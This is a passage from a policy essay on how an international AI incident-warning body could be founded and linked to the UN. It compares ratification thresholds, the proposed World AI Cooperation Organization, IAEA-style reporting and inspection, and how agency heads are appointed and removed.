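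The high seas treaty suggests that a treaty requiring many ratifications need not be slow to enter into force if any state's ratification counts. A low threshold does not guarantee speed, either. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which sets rules but does not create an organization, needs only five ratifications, three of them from the council's members. It opened for signature in September 2024, but Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reported in 2026 that no state had ratified it.

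### Which states an AI treaty should wait for

An AI agency's founders would face a harder version of the shipping problem. The United States and China host most of the leading developers. If the treaty required both to ratify, the agency's first members would include the governments that can get records from those companies, but either country could block the agency by not ratifying. In the United States, a third of the Senate plus one might be enough to prevent ratification. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty names 44 states that must ratify before it takes effect, and it is still not in force.

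If the treaty required neither, the agency could start within a year or two but might never get the information it needs most. Its members would learn about incidents mainly from the places where harm occurred. That would help somewhat, since a hospital in one country could warn hospitals elsewhere. But the members would often not know what had gone wrong inside the AI system or whether the developer had fixed it.

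Copying the maritime convention does not solve this. Many countries had large merchant fleets in 1948, so drafters could require seven of them to join without giving any one of them a veto. Only two countries dominate AI, so requiring both to join would give each a veto. If the treaty required only one, either China or the United States could meet the requirement without the other, which would then have an organization whose rules its main rival had helped write.

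Drafters who want a condition of this kind also need a way to measure which states lead in AI. They could use the location of company headquarters, the computing power in a country's data centres or the place where the largest models are trained. These measures can produce different rankings, and the rankings may change before the treaty takes effect. The maritime organization had a similar dispute at its first assembly, when members had to elect at least eight of the "largest ship-owning nations" to the safety committee. Liberia ranked third by registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but the assembly elected neither, partly because foreigners owned most of the ships under their flags. In 1960 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that registered tonnage was the right measure and that the committee was improperly composed. No measure of AI leadership is as well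 established as gross tonnage was for shipping.

A better compromise is to start the organization first and its most demanding duties later. The treaty could take effect after, say, twenty ratifications by any states, which would be enough to fund a staff and exchange reports. A duty to hand over company records could begin once a stated share of the world's leading developers were based in member countries. Hesitant states could then see the organization working before they joined. The second stage might never come, so the founders would have to decide whether the first is worth funding on its own.

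The shipping countries objected to the convention's commercial scope, so a narrower convention would probably have taken effect sooner. Similarly, a government that refuses to let an international body license its AI companies might still accept a duty to report incidents that threaten other countries. Founders who want the United States and China to join from the beginning will therefore probably have to give the agency fewer powers.

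### WAICO's route from proposal to ratification

The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, not including the United States, signed the agreement to establish it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Magliveras notes that Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia also signed.

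According to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), eight more governments signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has signatories but no members in the legal sense until three ratifications bring its agreement into force, so the term "founding member" is premature. On the day of the signing, Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, also described the organization as already founded.

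China's legislature decided on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so, as quoted in Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Two more ratifications were still needed. If China takes as long to deposit its ratification as it did with the high seas treaty, it will do so in late December.

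Three ratifications is an extremely low threshold, equal to 8% of the 38 signatories. WHO needed 26 when 61 states had signed. By setting the threshold so low, WAICO's founders have made it very unlikely that reluctant governments can delay the organization. It will still include one important AI state, China, which is the host and was the first to ratify. However, WAICO may begin with very few members and without the United States, which is home to leading AI companies.

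### What the WAICO agreement provides

According to Magliveras's summary of the agreement, Article 2 gives the organization four purposes: to develop AI for people's benefit, expand cooperation, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address its risks together. Article 3 limits the work to civilian AI and lists more specific functions, including matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, providing training, coordinating national rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source development. WAICO is also meant to promote global AI governance that converges with the UN's own work.

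The list does not mention receiving incident reports or warning governments. The purpose of addressing risks is broad enough for a voluntary reporting scheme, and the Council may create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up an office to handle incident reports without amending the treaty. Whether it could make reporting mandatory is less clear. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, but none of the clauses he describes clearly gives the Council power to bind members in that way. Governments that signed an agreement on cooperation might well dispute that it has this power.

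WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions at plenary sessions and elects its chairperson at the annual plenary, taking geographical balance into account. The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, so the Council's rules of procedure will probably have to do so.

Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of the member states must be present for the Council to decide anything. Members try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, two-thirds is 19.3, so 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, two-thirds is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes. The table gives the results for three sizes of membership, assuming everyone present votes.

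| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if only that number attends | Votes needed if all members attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gets lower figures, calculating that 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members and a single vote among three. If all the states present vote, these fall short of the required majority, since 13 out of 20 is only 65% and one out of two is only half. His figures work if one of the states present abstains and abstentions do not count as votes, as in the General Assembly, because 19 states would then be voting in the first case and one in the second. WAICO's rules of procedure should settle how to treat abstentions before the first contested vote.

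His underlying worry is still reasonable. If WAICO starts with three members, any two can run it, and they can outvote the third even if it is China. When only two attend, each can block the other. This would matter most at the beginning, when the Council has to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations. The first few states to ratify would make those choices for the other signatories, which gives a government with strong views a good reason to ratify early.

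Membership is open to all states, but the Council approves applications. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, and it still owes any contributions that have fallen due.

WAICO's funding rules are unusually broad. The Council sets the scale for members' annual contributions based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, and may also consider their level of development and capacity to pay. The postal classes have followed the UN's scale since 2022, according to the Asian-Pacific Postal Union's paper *Development of Financial Contributions System* (2025). China pays about 20% of the UN's regular budget and Russia about 2%, so a similar scale would make China by far the largest contributor to WAICO among the states that have signed.

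WAICO may also earn money from cooperative projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these contributions, and they must not distort the organization's purposes. Company money may do little harm when it funds training courses, but it would be a serious problem for an incident desk, which might have to warn about one of its own donors. The Council could address this by funding the desk only from members' contributions.

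### What WAICO would need to become a specialized agency

WAICO has no relationship agreement with the UN. Guterres attended the signing, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but neither fact gives it legal status in the UN system.

WAICO's founding treaty would first have to enter into force, so that WAICO had a Council able to approve an agreement with the UN. WAICO would then have to show ECOSOC that it meets the criteria in Article 57. The treaty is an agreement between governments, as the article requires, and civilian AI, training and technical standards fit well enough under "economic, social and related fields". The requirement of "wide international responsibilities" would be harder to meet with three members than with 38. ECOSOC would then have to negotiate terms, and the General Assembly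 and WAICO's Council would have to approve them.

An existing organization can become a specialized agency. The most recent one, the World Tourism Organization (now UN Tourism), began work under its own treaty in 1975 and became a specialized agency in December 2003. The United States was not a member at the time. Its absence from WAICO would not legally prevent an agreement with the UN either, and China could seek a majority among the developing countries that make up most of the General Assembly.

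WAICO would face harder questions than the tourism body did. ITU and UNESCO already work on AI standards and ethics, and ACABQ's worries about ODET show how easily concerns about duplication arise. Some governments might also object to the control WAICO's Council has over admissions. Any UN member can join WHO by accepting its constitution, and ECOSOC could ask WAICO for a similar guarantee. If the Council refused, a few early members could decide which UN members may join a UN agency.

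China may also prefer to keep WAICO independent. Specialized agency status would give WAICO legitimacy, but it would also have to report regularly to ECOSOC and would receive UN recommendations on how to coordinate its work. WAICO could instead seek observer status in the General Assembly, which would let it attend and speak without an agreement under Article 63. Under any of these arrangements, the United States would still have to decide for itself whether to join.

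## Linking a treaty organization to the UN as the IAEA is linked

An AI body linked to the UN as the IAEA is would need a founding treaty, as a specialized agency does. It would differ from a specialized agency in its agreement with the UN, because the IAEA made its agreement outside Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. The main argument for this form is its direct access to the Security Council, although the Council does not have to act on a report and the other two forms can also bring a matter before it.

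### From Eisenhower's speech to the agreement with the UN

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in a speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. A conference at UN headquarters approved the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, on 23 October 1956. The Statute opened for signature three days later and entered into force on 29 July 1957, more than three and a half years after the speech.

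According to the IAEA's published text, the Statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The last three had already tested nuclear weapons, while Canada and France had advanced nuclear programmes but no weapons. Under this formula, no two of the five countries could block the treaty, not even the United States and the Soviet Union together. Both wanted the IAEA, and both had ratified the Statute by the day it took effect.

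An AI treaty could copy the formula, but the result would be less certain. If the treaty required ratification by any three of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and South Korea, the last three could start the organization without the United States and China, which host most of the leading AI developers. The formula stops one or two reluctant governments from blocking a treaty, but it does not make them join.

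The link with the UN came quickly because officials prepared it before the IAEA existed. The Statute's annex set up a preparatory commission on the day the Statute opened for signature. On 11 January 1957 the General Assembly told one of its advisory committees to negotiate with that commission, according to the UN General Assembly's *Draft Relationship Agreement between the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy* (1957). The two sides agreed on nearly all of the text on 24 June, five weeks before the Statute took effect. The IAEA's members approved the agreement on 23 October, and the General Assembly approved it on 14 November, 108 days after the Statute took effect.

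The negotiators had trouble agreeing on the draft's description of the IAEA as "primarily responsible" for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. They removed "primarily" and recorded in an exchange of letters that the IAEA would have "the leading position in this field", according to the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959). Negotiators would probably argue longer over the description of an AI organization, because ITU, UNESCO and ODET already work on AI.

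### What the IAEA must report

Article III of the Statute sets out the IAEA's ordinary reporting duties, and the relationship agreement repeats them. The IAEA must report on its activities to the General Assembly every year. It must report to the Security Council "when appropriate" and notify the Council whenever its work raises a question of international peace and security. It also reports to ECOSOC and other UN organs on matters that concern them. A specialized agency, by contrast, deals mainly with ECOSOC.

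Article XII.C deals with non-compliance, when a state breaks the conditions it accepted for the use of nuclear material. The steps are as follows:

1. Inspectors report the non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's main decision-making body.
2. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to put things right immediately.
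3. The Board reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials.

Once the Board has found non-compliance, it "shall" report the case, so it cannot keep a finding private. It decides by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. The Board has 35 members and needs 24 for a quorum, so 13 votes can be enough even if everyone present votes. When the Board reported Syria to the Security Council in June 2011, 17 members voted in favour, 6 voted against and 11 abstained. The General Conference, where all IAEA members sit, can return other reports meant for the UN to the Board for changes, but the Statute exempts non-compliance reports.

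An AI treaty could include a similar clause for members that hide serious incidents. That clause would not be enough for a warning service, because Article XII.C applies only when a state has broken a promise. An AI agent can hack into a foreign database without any government breaking a promise. The IAEA's duty to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence is a better model for such cases, because it requires no finding of fault.

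The notification duty has a gap that the drafters of an AI treaty should close. The Statute requires "the Agency" to notify the Council but doesn't specify whether the director general can do this alone or needs the Board's consent. If a dangerous AI system were spreading between countries, a dispute over who could send the notice might delay it. A treaty could let the organization's head notify the Council immediately and inform the governing body afterwards.

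### What the UN can and cannot tell the IAEA to do

In the relationship agreement, the UN recognizes the IAEA as an "autonomous international organization". Under Article V, the IAEA must consider any General Assembly resolution about its work and, if the UN asks, report on what it or its members did as a result. The IAEA does not have to follow the resolution's recommendations.

The UN has other ways to influence the IAEA. It can propose subjects for discussion, which the director general must put on the provisional agenda of the appropriate IAEA body. The Secretary-General can attend meetings of the Board and the General Conference and speak on matters of common interest, but cannot vote. The General Assembly can comment on the administrative side of the IAEA's budget. None of these powers lets the UN choose which country the IAEA inspects or change the contents of IAEA reports.

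The Security Council has more power. Under Article IX, the IAEA must give the Council the information and assistance it requests for maintaining or restoring peace. This duty overrides the agreement's confidentiality protection, which otherwise lets the IAEA withhold information that a member or anyone else gave it in confidence.

This clause would need careful thought in an AI agreement. A company might tell the organization about a security weakness it had not yet fixed. If the Security Council asked for the file, all fifteen members could see it, including governments with large hacking programmes. Companies that expected this would leave out the most useful details. The agreement could instead require the organization to tell the Council what had happened and who was at risk, and let it hold back technical details until the company had fixed the weakness.

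The Council can also give the IAEA work that goes beyond a state's existing commitments. After the Gulf War in 1991, the Council demanded in a binding resolution that Iraq give up its nuclear weapons programme, and asked the IAEA's director general to inspect the sites and remove or destroy the material. The resolution obliged Iraq to accept inspections that went much further than its agreement with the IAEA. The Council could give an AI organization extra powers in the same way, provided no permanent member vetoed the resolution. The organization would need staff who could do the work, but its legal form would matter less than the resolution.

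### Other organizations with the same label

The IAEA has unusually strong reporting duties for a related organization. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the most similar arrangement, while the World Trade Organization has no duty to report to the UN.

| Organization | Legal basis of the link | Duty to report | Route to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Relationship agreement, 1957 | Every year to the General Assembly, and to other organs on matters that concern them | The Board must report non-compliance |
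| OPCW | Relationship agreement, signed in 2000 and approved in 2001 | Regularly, as its Executive Council instructs | Grave cases go through the Secretary-General |
| Preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty | Relationship agreement, 2000 | Must keep the UN informed, but formal reports are optional | Optional reports through the Secretary-General |
| International Organization for Migration (IOM) | Relationship agreement, 2016 | Only if IOM considers a report appropriate | Its head may attend if the Council invites them |
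| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Exchange of letters, 1995 | None | No special route |

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. The convention requires the OPCW's Executive Council to bring especially grave and urgent cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The OPCW's agreement with the UN sends these cases through the Secretary-General, who has no power under it to withhold them. The agreement also requires the OPCW to provide information if the General Assembly or the Security Council asks, according to the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001).

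The two organizations took more than four years to settle this agreement. The General Assembly asked for it in May 1997 and approved it in September 2001, although both sides had applied it provisionally since signing it in October 2000. An AI organization should not assume that its link with the UN will come as quickly as the IAEA's did, but it could also apply its agreement provisionally from signature.

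The OPCW agreement also covers suspected chemical weapons use in states outside the convention. In such cases, the OPCW must cooperate with the Secretary-General and lend its resources on request. In 2013 OPCW experts joined a UN team that confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. Syria was not a party to the convention at the time of the attack, but its government agreed to let the team in. A similar clause would help an AI organization that the United States or China had not joined. Its specialists could work on an incident in a non-member country under the Secretary-General's authority, if that country agreed.

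The states that had signed the nuclear test-ban treaty created its preparatory commission by a resolution in November 1996. The commission is still working, although the treaty is not yet in force. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement to regulate the relationship between the United Nations and the Preparatory* (2000) recognizes that this resolution gave the commission the standing of an international organization. The CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement to regulate* describes the agreement as the UN's first with a preparatory commission. The commission must keep the UN informed and provide information on request, but it can decide whether to submit formal reports.

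The commission runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It cannot carry out the treaty's on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. An interim AI commission could likewise keep its warning service going for many years if ratifications were slow. But it would depend much more on what governments and companies chose to tell it, whereas the test-ban stations can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away.

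IOM began work in 1951 and became a related organization 65 years later. The General Assembly asked for an agreement on 27 April 2016 and approved it within three months, on 25 July, according to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement concerning the Relationship between the United Nations and the International Organization* (2016). The agreement describes IOM as independent and "non-normative", meaning it does not set rules for states. IOM may report to the General Assembly if it "decides it to be appropriate". IOM announced that it had become a "Related Organization", a term the agreement does not use.

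Migration is an economic and social subject, so IOM could have argued that it belonged among the specialized agencies. Its case suggests that an organization in a field covered by Article 57 can instead become a related organization, with looser ties to the UN, if its members and the UN prefer that. WAICO could seek a similar agreement once its treaty is in force. It would then join the UN's coordination meetings without having to report regularly to ECOSOC, though the General Assembly would still have to approve the agreement.

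**The WTO** has the loosest link of the five. *GATT/WTO Members Want No Formal Links with UN* (Raghavan, 1994) describes a meeting of trade delegations shortly before the WTO began work. More than twenty delegations spoke, and a participant said that none had supported making the WTO a specialized agency. Instead, the heads of the WTO and the UN exchanged letters on 29 September 1995 about cooperation between their staffs (United Nations, 1996). ECOSOC "took note with satisfaction" of the letters that December (ECOSOC, *Arrangements governing the framework for cooperation between the United Nations*, 1995).

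An AI organization could make a similar arrangement within weeks, because two officials can sign letters without a General Assembly vote. The letters could cover shared meetings and the exchange of incident reports. But a future head of either organization could let the cooperation lapse, and the General Assembly would have no right to an annual report.

### Is direct access to the Security Council worth having?

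When the IAEA reports a case to the Security Council, the report carries the authority of an expert organization, but the Council's members decide how to respond. A vote on whether to discuss a subject is procedural, so nine of the fifteen members can approve it and no member can veto it. However, any permanent member can veto a decision to impose sanctions or demand inspections.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which treats the IAEA as a model for monitoring the computing power behind AI, cites Iran and North Korea as evidence that the system can detect violations and trigger an international response. The detection was real, but the response was often slow:

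- **North Korea:** The Board reported it to the Council in April 1993. The Council urged it to cooperate the following month, but imposed sanctions only after its first nuclear test in 2006.
- **Iran:** The director general described years of hidden nuclear work in November 2003. The Board found non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December.
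- **Syria:** The Council discussed the Board's 2011 report but took no action.

In Iran's case, the Board reported to the Council more than two years after the director general's account. Its members wanted time for diplomacy. That may have been reasonable for a nuclear programme that would take years to produce a weapon, but an AI incident could spread to other countries in a few hours.

A Secretariat office could reach the Security Council sooner. Under Article 99 of the Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council's attention any matter that they think may threaten international peace and security. The Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting. If an incident desk in ODET received an alarming report in the morning, the Secretary-General could write to the Council that afternoon without waiting for a governing body to vote.

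António Guterres invoked Article 99 on 6 December 2023 over the war in Gaza. The Security Council met two days later, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling for a ceasefire. Article 99 therefore gave him a quick hearing but no more control over the result than the IAEA's Board has.

Article 99 also depends on one person's judgement. It says the Secretary-General "may" act, so nobody can require them to. Secretaries-General have invoked it expressly only a handful of times since 1945, partly because doing so amounts to a public statement that peace is at risk. Most AI incidents would not meet that standard. The break-in at the Australian health statistics database was serious for Australia, but few people would call it a threat to international peace. A Secretary-General might also hesitate to accuse a permanent member based on an early and uncertain report.

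A specialized agency could have its own channel to the Security Council. WHO's agreement with the UN requires it to give the Council information and assistance on request. An AI agency's agreement could require it to notify the Council of certain incidents without waiting for a request. The founding treaty could also copy Article XII.C, because that clause comes from the IAEA's own Statute and does not depend on the IAEA's status as a related organization.

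The Security Council can take up an agency's subject even if the agency has no special channel to it. In September 2014 the Council met on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, heard from WHO's director-general and declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. Any UN member can also bring a dangerous situation to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter. In the incident case, Australia could do this itself and cite a report from the AI body as evidence, whatever the body's legal form.

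The main advantage of the IAEA's arrangement over Article 99 is that the Board must report a case to the Security Council after finding non-compliance. This would be useful against a government that repeatedly hid incidents, because a majority of the Board could send the case to the Council even if the Secretary-General stayed silent, but it would be less useful for urgent warnings. A specialized agency could have the same duty, so access to the Council is a weak reason to prefer the IAEA's form. Subject matter is a stronger reason, because an organization that dealt mainly with military AI would need an agreement outside Article 57.

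### How far AI resembles nuclear material

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean inspections as well as the legal link to the UN. The IAEA can check states' promises partly because nuclear material is scarce, physical and traceable. Inspectors can weigh it, seal it and compare the amount in a store with the records. But an AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes and run in another country. In its 2024 report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI said the limits of the comparison were clear.

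*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists this contrast between software and physical material among three main criticisms of the IAEA comparison. But developers train the most capable AI systems on large numbers of specialized chips, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can count chips and measure power use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore proposes adapting the IAEA's mix of site visits, cameras, satellite images and records of material to AI computing power.

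Such monitoring works best for the training of very large models. It is weaker after training, because a model needs far less computing power to run than to train. Counting chips also does not show what they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that companies that own their hardware are harder to monitor. Financial regulators can work through banks, which handle and record other people's transactions, but a developer that runs its own data centre has no such intermediary to report on it.

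*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a harder problem. A nuclear inspector can measure uranium without being able to build a bomb, but an AI inspector may need tools and skills close to the developer's to judge what an advanced system can do. Without them, the inspector has to rely on the developer's own tests. An international organization could borrow experts from national AI security institutes or use other AI systems for the examination, but it would then depend on the governments and companies that supplied them.

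Critics also doubt that governments agree enough about the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that the bombing of Hiroshima produced a unified response and that AI has not. But agreement on nuclear weapons was slower and weaker than this suggests. An American plan for international control failed at the UN soon after the war, and the IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, during the Cold War. Its founders agreed on a limited organization while they continued to build weapons. The United States and China might similarly accept a narrow duty to report incidents without agreeing on how dangerous AI is overall.

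The IAEA's founders could also offer states help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture in return for accepting checks. Part of the original plan, a shared store of nuclear fuel, did not work out as intended, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, but technical help remained a reason to join. An AI organization would have less to offer, because private companies already sell access to their systems in most countries. It could provide training and computing power to poorer members, while wealthy members would probably care more about getting early, detailed warnings.

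Supporters of AI inspections would also have to specify what inspectors would check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies three decisions: what the system would certify, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how the response would escalate if problems continued. Nuclear inspections mainly certify a quantity of material. AI inspections could certify the number of chips at a site, the size of a training run, or the results of a safety test. A treaty that promised only "IAEA-style verification" would leave all three decisions to later negotiations.

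The incident body avoids some of these difficulties because it only has to learn about particular events, much as the IAEA receives notices of nuclear accidents, rather than track every chip or model. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI similarly likened the sharing of AI incidents to the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and WHO's monitoring of disease. But a radiation leak can set off detectors in neighbouring countries, as Chernobyl did in Sweden in 1986, while an AI agent that copies a database may leave clear traces only in the logs of the victim and the developer. The body would then need both sets of records to establish what happened.

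## Who appoints, instructs and removes the head

The independence of an AI warning body depends on who appoints, instructs and removes its head, how long the head serves, who decides what the body publishes, and whether courts have jurisdiction over its staff and files. A body may do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. The table applies these criteria to one example of each legal form.

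| | Secretariat office (ODET) | Specialized agency (WHO) | Related organization (IAEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Secretary-General | World Health Assembly, after the Executive Board nominates | Board of Governors, with the General Conference's approval |
| Term | Normally up to five years, renewable | Five years, renewable once | Four years, with no limit on renewals |
| Removal | Secretary-General, under staff rules | World Health Assembly, for very grave reasons and after a hearing | No procedure in the Statute |
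| Instructions | From the Secretary-General | From the governing bodies | From the Board |
| Publication | Secretary-General decides | Director-general declares emergencies | Board decides whether to release inspection reports |
| Legal protection | 1946 convention | 1947 convention | Separate agreement of 1959 |

### The head of a Secretariat office

Under Article 100 of the Charter, UN staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or from "any other authority external to the Organization", and governments promise not to try to influence them. The rule also covers instructions from companies, so a UN official who took orders from OpenAI would break it. But the article sets no penalty for a government that ignores it. It also does not protect the head of an office from the Secretary-General, who chooses the head, supervises their work and decides whether to renew their contract.

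The office is therefore only as independent as the Secretary-General. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General under Article 97 of the UN Charter, but only on the Security Council's recommendation. A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Candidates must also publish a vision statement and disclose their campaign funding, as the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* explains.

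António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. By 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led its tenth straw poll, an informal secret vote, with 11 votes, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates received eight votes, and one permanent member opposed her, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

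Massoud (2026), in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, points out that the Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree on a Secretary-General. Some diplomats think one of the under-secretaries-general could act as caretaker. If an incident desk in ODET needed approval for a warning on 1 January, its staff might not know who could give it.

The next Secretary-General's views on AI will matter a great deal to any Secretariat office for AI. One candidate has called for AI to be regulated much like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026), but such rules could come with any of the three legal forms. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) want Guterres's successor to build on several projects he announced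 in July, including a global fund for AI and a child safety pledge. A Secretary-General with other priorities could give them much less attention.

The Secretary-General also controls what an office publishes. In June 2016 Ban Ki-moon's annual report on children in war listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among the forces that kill and injure children. Within days he took the coalition off the list and said publicly that he had to consider threats to cut off money for UN programmes. Article 100 protected the staff who wrote the report, but it did not prevent him from removing their finding.

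Governments can also change an office's mandate by passing another Assembly resolution. They are due to review the Global Digital Compact, the source of ODET's mandate, in the session that opens in September 2027. Amending a treaty is much harder. In 1999, IAEA members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board, but it is still not in force because too few have ratified it. This makes it equally hard for hostile governments to weaken a treaty organization and for its supporters to give it new powers as AI changes.

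### The head of a treaty organization

The head of a specialized agency or related organization answers to its members rather than to the Secretary-General. At the IAEA, a candidate for director general needs two-thirds of the Board's votes and then the General Conference's approval. Yukiya Amano of Japan won the Board's vote in July 2009 by 23 to 11 with one abstention, the minimum he needed.

No state has a veto on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can protect a head whom a major power dislikes. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei, after disputes with him over Iraq and Iran, but it found little support and gave up. In the Security Council, where it does have a veto, the United States blocked a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996, although the other fourteen members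 supported him.

A treaty organization loses this advantage if its members decide by consensus, as they do at the WTO. The WTO had no director-general from September 2020 until March 2021. According to Third World Network, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala could take the post only after the United States dropped its opposition following Joe Biden's election.

Members acting together can still give the head orders. The IAEA Statute forbids the director general to take instructions from outside the agency, but puts the director general under the Board's control. WHO's head has more freedom in an emergency. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an international emergency although his expert committee had split nine to six against doing so. The head of an AI warning body would need similar authority to issue a warning when expert advisers are divided.

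### The 1996 opinion on WHO's field

A treaty organization's head also has to stay within the subject the treaty covers. In 1993 WHO's members asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In July 1996 the Court refused to answer, by 11 votes to 3, because the question fell outside the scope of WHO's activities.

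A specialized agency may ask the Court only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. The Court accepted that WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. But those effects are the same whether or not the use of the weapon is lawful, so the judges concluded that the question of legality fell outside the scope of WHO's activities. States give each organization limited powers for a particular purpose, which the Court called the "principle of speciality". Within the UN system, responsibility for the use of force and disarmament belongs to the UN itself. On the same day, the Court did answer a similar question from the General Assembly, whose remit is far wider.

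Suppose an army's AI agent got into hospital networks in several countries. Under the Court's reasoning, an agency with a mandate to prevent harm from AI could warn the hospitals but could not rule on whether the army had acted lawfully. WAICO's agreement limits it to civilian AI, so a member might object even to the warning. Drafters can avoid that dispute by defining the agency's field by who is harmed rather than who owns the system. A Secretariat office has an advantage here because the UN already deals with peace and security, but the office's own mandate must still cover the task.

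### Legal personality and immunity

If the body issues a warning that names a company, the company may sue, or a government may try to seize the files behind the warning. A treaty organization normally has legal personality, and its founding treaty may protect it further. For example, UNCITRAL reproduces a draft statute for an advisory centre on investment disputes. The draft declares the centre's archives inviolable "wherever they may be" and gives its staff immunity for their official acts.

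A Secretariat office shares the UN's immunity. The 1946 convention protects the UN from lawsuits and its premises and documents from searches. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised, by 14 votes to 1, that a UN human rights expert was immune from defamation suits that companies and others had brought in Malaysia over a magazine interview.

An office may be the safer form for an AI body that needs immunity in American courts. Many of the companies it might name are American, and the United States has joined the 1946 convention but not the 1947 one for specialized agencies. Treaty organizations there depend for immunity largely on a 1945 American law, which generally covers only organizations the United States takes part in. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that immunity under this law is no wider than a foreign government's, which does not cover most commercial activity. An AI agency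 that the United States had declined to join might have no immunity in American courts. It would be safer keeping its files and staff in a host country that had promised protection by treaty.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the director-general of the OPCW most of the usual protections. All member states, meeting as the Conference, appoint the director-general on the recommendation of a 41-member Executive Council. The term is four years, renewable once, and the director-general may not take instructions from any government. But the convention has no rule for removing a director-general.

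José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in May 1997. In May 2000, a year early, the members reappointed him by acclamation for a second term that was due to end in May 2005. The United States supported him then, but by January 2002 it wanted him to leave.

American officials first asked Brazil to recall Bustani, according to his letters in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). Brazil replied that it had no say in his future. On 28 February the American representative asked Bustani directly to resign, and he refused. He argued that both requests broke the convention, which requires members to respect the international character of his post.

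According to Brugger (2002), *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, the United States accused Bustani of financial mismanagement, contempt for the Executive Council, and offering inspectors for Iraq over members' objections. It also alleged that he had threatened punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him. It criticized his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention as well, less than a year before it invaded the country. Bustani answered that auditors had found no mismanagement and that the shortage of money came from low budgets and unpaid dues, including American ones. He believed that Washington wanted someone more obedient.

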